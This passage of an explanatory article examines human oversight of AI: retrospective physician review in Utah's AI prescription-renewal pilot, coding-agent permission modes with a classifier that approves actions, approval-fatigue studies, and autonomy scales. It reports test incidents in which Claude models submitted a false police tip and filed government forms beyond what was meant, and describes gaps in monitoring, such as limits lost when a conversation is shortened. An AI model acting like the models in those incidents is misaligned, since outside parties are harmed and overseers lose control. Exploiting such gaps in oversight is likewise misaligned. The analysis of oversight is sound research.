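| Cases checked without finding an error | The error rate could still be as high as | Chance of including a one-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (an equal share for one drug class) | 10% | 3% |
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 71% |

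The last row assumes that physicians review every case in phase 2, as the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare instead describes a 10% sample in that phase, which would be 100 cases. The chance that the cases reviewed in phase 2 include an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would then fall from 63% to about 10%.

These figures assume one renewal per patient and reviewers who recognise every error. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, the chance of finding the rare error in phase 1 falls from 22% to 14%. The figures also assume that the first patients resemble later ones, but people who try a chatbot early may be younger and healthier. The memo acknowledges that nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from other patients.

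Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many referrals were overcautious. Approving just those extra cases would raise its approval rate from 72% to about 81%. But a looser rule would probably also let through some cases that physicians had been right to stop, and the first 250 checks would not show how many.

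### How errors build up before review

With later review, the number of patients an error affects depends on how many cases somebody reviews and how soon.

Imagine that the AI issues $v$ renewals a day, that a fraction $e$ of them have the same fault, and that physicians review a random fraction $s$, each one $D$ days after the AI issued it. On average, the AI will issue $1/s$ faulty renewals before one lands in the sample. It will issue another $veD$ while that case waits for review. The average total when a physician first sees the fault is therefore

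$$\frac{1}{s} + veD$$

With one fault in every 1,000 renewals, the totals are:

| Review | 200 renewals a day | 2,000 renewals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, one day later | 1 | 3 |
| Every case, 30 days later | 7 | 61 |
| 5% of cases, one day later | 20 | 22 |
| 5% of cases, 30 days later | 26 | 80 |

The size of the sample matters most at low volume, but at high volume the delay before review matters much more, because the AI keeps issuing faulty renewals while the case that would reveal the fault waits to be reviewed. A review schedule that works for a small pilot may be too slow for a popular service, even if the error rate stays the same. The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase 2, though the state told the medical board that they would happen soon after each prescription.

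The harm from a mistaken renewal depends on the medicine and on when the patient takes it. A patient who renews a week before running out may not have taken any of the new tablets when a physician reviews the case the next day. Many mistakes with an allergy tablet are easy to correct even after a month. But if an ulcer makes a blood thinner dangerous, the patient could bleed in the first few days, and cancelling the remaining tablets won't undo that. A monthly review of a 30-day renewal could come after the patient has finished the supply.

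### More cases or more time per case

Prior approval also takes time, and waiting for a medicine can do harm. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets on a Friday may go without until a physician reviews the renewal request. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Many of those people have other reasons for not doing so, such as cost, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths.

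If a service handled 2,000 renewals a day, physicians would need 100 hours to spend three minutes on each, and in three minutes a physician mostly has to accept the AI's summary. In the same 100 hours, physicians could spend an hour on each case in a 5% sample. That would give them time to obtain the patient's medical record, call the patient and check whether the AI had handled similar cases in the same way.

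Later review can also reveal patterns that no single case shows. Suppose the chatbot asks people on blood thinners whether they have started any new "prescriptions". Patients who take ibuprofen bought at a supermarket truthfully answer no, although ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding. That answer looks normal to a physician approving one renewal, but a reviewer who finds that all of last month's 300 patients answered no would have good reason to suspect a problem with the question.

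Later review can also draw on events after the decision, such as a hospital admission, but the agreement doesn't make full use of this advantage. Its phase 2 reviews cover the history the AI took, its interaction checks and its reasoning, all of which a physician could have assessed before the decision. Doctronic has to report harmful outcomes only if it becomes aware of them, and a hospital treating a patient for a bleed has no particular reason to notify Doctronic.

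### Choosing which cases to review

Once physicians stop reviewing every renewal, someone has to choose which ones they review. The agreement includes elements of the three usual methods for choosing, and each method tends to miss different errors.

With random selection, every renewal has the same chance of review, so the results give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. But rare, serious errors are easy to miss. If 200 of a month's 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners and four of those are wrong, a 5% random sample has only about a 19% chance of including any of the four.

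Risk-based selection concentrates on cases that seem more likely to be wrong or to cause serious harm. With the same 500 reviews, physicians could check all 200 renewals for blood thinners, which would show them all four errors, and choose the other 300 at random from the rest. They could still estimate the overall error rate by giving each randomly chosen case more weight, since it stands for about 33 others. Risk-based selection fails when nobody has recognised the risk. The quarterly analysis of escalated cases has the same weakness, because the AI escalates only cases in which something has triggered a warning. Those cases are useful for studying overcaution, but they won't include a dangerous renewal that the AI approved with confidence.

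Complaints can add information that is missing from the file. Under the agreement, the chatbot must tell patients how to complain to the state, and Doctronic must pass on the complaints it receives. But a patient is much more likely to notice a refused renewal than a harmful one. Someone who feels dizzy may blame their age rather than a tablet they have taken for years. If complaints were the main source of cases, the company would mostly hear about refusals and might respond by making the AI less cautious.

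Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation. That would cover far more cases than physicians could, and might catch obvious mistakes within minutes. But the model could overlook the same problems as the AI it is checking, so human reviewers would still need to examine a random sample of conversations to find out what it misses.

### What reviewers need from the job

Evidence about people who regularly review an AI system's past work is scarce. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (October 2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors checked conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor read anonymised logs and commented on at least five conversations a week, alongside their normal teaching.

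The tutors found the work repetitive, and they couldn't see whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their combined feedback first, and used it to update the assistant only once. The researchers then changed the review screen. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the job more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of community, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a missing connection between a reviewer's comments and what the system does next.

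The study was small and examined the tutors' experience of the work rather than how many errors they caught. The stakes were also lower than in medicine, but the problem with feedback could easily arise in Utah. A physician who reports the same poorly worded question for three months without hearing back would have little reason to look carefully in the fourth. The filter was popular because it let reviewers pick interesting cases, but the cases they review are then no longer a random sample.

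### When the two forms complement each other

The state's proposal for blood thinners combines prior approval with retrospective review. The chatbot would first ask about bleeding, planned operations and other medicines, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician before renewal. The first supply would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and have a review twice a year after that. The questions would catch some dangers before renewal, and the short first supply would limit how long an unnoticed mistake could continue.

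Prior approval is most useful when an error could do irreversible harm, the patient can safely wait, and the physician has enough information to recognise the error. Later review suits medicines for which delay is the bigger danger or most mistakes are easy to correct. This approach resembles Canada's rule that a person must make decisions whose effects are hard to reverse, but it also considers the harm from waiting. Physicians would probably continue to approve blood thinner renewals in advance long after they had stopped doing so for vitamin C. Utah's phases instead move all the medicines together after a fixed number of patients.

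Later review also checks the approvals themselves. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation that supports suspending the pilot, warns that busy physicians may rubber-stamp the AI's conclusions, and wants records of when they overrule it. A blind check like the one at the benefits office would work here too, especially if an outside physician did it with the full medical records. If many of the mistakes came from missing records, access to those records would help far more than approving renewals more carefully.

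Cases should also be able to return to prior approval when reviewers find problems. If reviewers found that the chatbot kept failing to identify ibuprofen use, Doctronic could require a physician to approve every blood thinner renewal until it had corrected the question and tested the new version. The agreement has no such automatic rule, though the state can order changes or end the pilot at any time. Mello has also warned, according to TechTarget, that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at the start. A rule that sent each major software update back to phase 1 would address that, but another 250 patients would have to wait for a physician each time.

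## Coding agents: from approving each action to monitoring

Many software developers have already moved from approving each step in advance to looser supervision, much as Utah plans to do for prescriptions. They use coding agents, AI programs that read a project's files, write code and run commands on the developer's computer. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to require the user's approval for most actions by default. Since August 2026, new sessions have increasingly started in a mode in which a second AI model does most of the approving.

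### What the agent can do without asking

Suppose an online shop prints the wrong delivery date, and a developer asks the agent to fix it. The agent reads the relevant files, changes one of them, runs the tests and "pushes" the change, which means sending it to the team's shared copy of the code. It might then try to put the new version on the live site. Claude Code has six permission modes. Four of them handle these steps as follows, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and a newer version of the same page:

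| Step | Manual | Accept edits | Auto | Bypass permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Change a project file | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | Asks | Second model decides | Runs |
| Push the change | Asks | Asks | Second model decides, normally yes | Runs |
| Update the live site | Asks | Asks | Second model decides, normally no | Runs |

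In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit code until the user approves the plan. In "don't ask" mode, it refuses any action it would otherwise have to ask about, unless the user has allowed that action in advance. Users can also write their own rules, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode.

The second model in auto mode is called the classifier. Anthropic explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier doesn't return a decision, the action doesn't run. The user can also type a limit such as "don't push", which the classifier enforces. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens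 a long conversation and drops that message.

A user can interrupt the agent to stop or redirect it, and can press Shift+Tab to change modes during a session. But when a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it. A developer who meant only to leave plan mode could therefore start the agent working by mistake. The error would resemble the Patriot officer's "ready" order on a smaller scale.

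Other makers have similar arrangements. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks the user before it edits files outside its workspace or runs commands that need network access (*Agent approvals & security*). One setting sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead (*Auto-review*). Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its automatic mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

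### The user's role in each mode

The modes differ most clearly in what happens if the developer goes to lunch:

| Mode | If the user walks away | Closest human role |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The agent stops at the first edit | Approval |
| Accept edits | It edits files, then stops at the first command that needs permission | Approval for commands, later review for edits |
| Plan | It stops when the plan is ready | Approval of the whole plan at once |
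| Auto | It continues unless the classifier keeps blocking it | Monitoring |
| Don't ask | It does whatever the rules allow | Retrospective review, with limits set in advance |
| Bypass permissions | It continues | Monitoring, or retrospective review if nobody is watching |

No mode gives the user a limited time to veto an action. Auto mode still requires approval, but the classifier gives it, so a company could truthfully promise that every risky command needs approval even if no human ever sees those commands.

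Reviewing work after the agent has acted suits file edits better than commands. A developer can compare the old and new versions of a file and restore the old one, but can't undo a command that sent an email or deleted a database with no backup.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it next stops.)

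Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users now monitor the agent instead of approving each step, and use their attention more efficiently. But many of them may have stopped checking, and interrupt only when the agent is slow or obviously off course.

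More recent figures don't settle how closely people oversee coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Salerno, Gao and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that 69% interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary and 52% check its work afterwards. But 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default.

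Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. One might expect them to take more of these other precautions if experienced users were simply supervising in a different way. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did.

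### What would separate the two readings

The higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems, because experienced users may give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. If those figures applied to the experienced users and beginners in the earlier study, beginners would interrupt about once per 100 actions (5% ÷ 5) and experienced users about 0.75 times (9% ÷ 12). Experienced users would then interrupt less often per action, even though they interrupt more often per turn. This is only an illustration, because the later study defines expertise as knowledge of the task's subject, not experience with the tool.

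The average would also be 9% if half of the experienced users interrupted in 18% of turns and the other half never did. Each person's interruption rate, counted per action, would show whether this is happening.

In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Monitoring works reasonably well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but badly when a single command deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. Even a watchful user might therefore miss the errors that approval was supposed to prevent.

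The most direct test would be to plant harmless commands that look dangerous in real sessions and compare how often beginners and experienced users catch them in each mode. The change of default in August also offers a natural experiment, because many beginners now start in auto mode without having chosen it. If these beginners interrupt in 9% of turns from the start, the earlier rise probably came from the mode and had little to do with experience. If they still interrupt in only 5%, they are neither approving most actions nor interrupting more often to compensate.

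### How many dangerous commands people catch

Like the Polish clerks' low rate of changes, a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic points out that users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. Closer attention to plans may explain part of the difference, but a plan is also a draft, and people often send a draft back because they want something slightly different.

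A controlled experiment is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the overlap:

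| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

Requiring these testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have blocked only six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be an underestimate for real work. The comparison also omits false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100% despite being unusable.

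Catch rates fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but part of the decline could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later data.

Self-report surveys give a more favorable picture. Salerno and colleagues found that 48% believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which would defeat the purpose of using a faster tool.

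Developers who review code carefully don't seem to review an agent's actions much more carefully either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Code review can't replace reviewing actions, since a command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the code.

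Setting rules in advance may protect users less than approving each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared three arrangements in a simulated day of agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants either reviewed every action, answered only the requests that a model passed on to them, or wrote standing rules beforehand. The model passed on all seven excessive actions, along with three others. The standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so the same person still had to decide later.

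### Scales that name the user's role

The ten-level scale and the driving levels mostly classify the machine. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead name each level after what the user does:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
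3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks for preferences and feedback. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over.
4. **Approver.** The user decides on the requests that the agent brings to them.
5. **Observer.** The user watches the agent work.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Better models therefore don't have to run with less supervision, contrary to a common assumption.

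The role names can be confusing. "Approver" is the second-highest level of autonomy, yet by the same account a developer in manual mode, who approves nearly everything, is using an agent with low autonomy. The level of autonomy depends on how often the person approves actions as well as on their role. Wu and colleagues originally used these five roles in their survey, but people who tried it out found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

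Users also help decide how much autonomy an agent has. In the final survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2%. One developer can therefore approve each action while another using the same product only monitors, and either can switch with a keystroke.

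*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a scale that rates an agent from the code that runs it, without giving the agent a task. The scale has two attributes, impact and oversight. A buyer could use the scores to compare products before installing them, but scores based on code can't show whether users read the approval prompts.

A scale of user roles has the opposite gap, because it doesn't show how much damage the agent could do. Feng and colleagues treat that separately as "agency", which depends partly on the agent's tools. Approving an agent's commands on a live customer database may be much riskier than observing an agent that has only a calculator, even though the approver is more involved. An organisation needs to rate both the user's role and the agent's agency. It also needs to record who or what approves actions, since in auto mode a separate classifier does this, rather than the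 working agent or the user.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent must pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plans, commands and results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over months, they also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge, a problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, which makes careful checking even harder.

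The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue, and Wu and colleagues found that 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. But 83% also said that agents reduced their workload, so supervision can be tiring and still be easier than doing the work. As evidence of lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Neither shows that a developer who has supervised agents for a year is worse at spotting a bad command. The difference matters to employers because fatigue may pass after a break, while lost skill would need retraining.

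The article answers three alternative views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** The reply is that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust.
- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** The authors partly agree, but explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes the same attention that is running out. Better screens also can't fix long shifts or a mismatch between the reviewer and the task.
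- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that perfect agents are unrealistic, and that training on users' preferences can reward whatever pleases an inattentive user.

The second reply is the most convincing, but tools may help. Developers who inspect diffs (displays of which lines have changed) were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. The diff may give them something specific to check, or they may just be more careful.

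The classifier's results pose a different challenge, because they suggest handing routine approval to a machine. The article recommends automated checks for matters that need no human judgement, and its case for keeping people involved is stronger for questions such as whether the agent is solving the right problem. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so many developers already concentrate on what the agent should do.

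Mitchell and colleagues also suggest ways to detect when a reviewer is paying less attention. An employer could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers overrule the agent less often, and whether they catch errors planted in its work. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on these measures. A reviewer who knows they are being timed can wait before clicking "approve", though planted errors are harder to game.

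### A false tip to the police

In a test by Anthropic on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

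The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of the detectives' time. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a detective had taken the tip seriously, the police could have questioned someone or raised a family's hopes long before Anthropic told them it was false. A call the next morning could have prevented most of that. Late detection also leaves more time for similar errors, as with the faulty renewals in Utah. Anderson describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

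Approving every click in a large automated test would be impractical, but Anthropic could have required approval only before the model sent a form to an outside organisation, the step that the company could not undo by itself. Similarly, 65% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted coding agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. A reviewer who sees a few such requests a day would probably also read them more carefully than one who has already answered 50 routine prompts.
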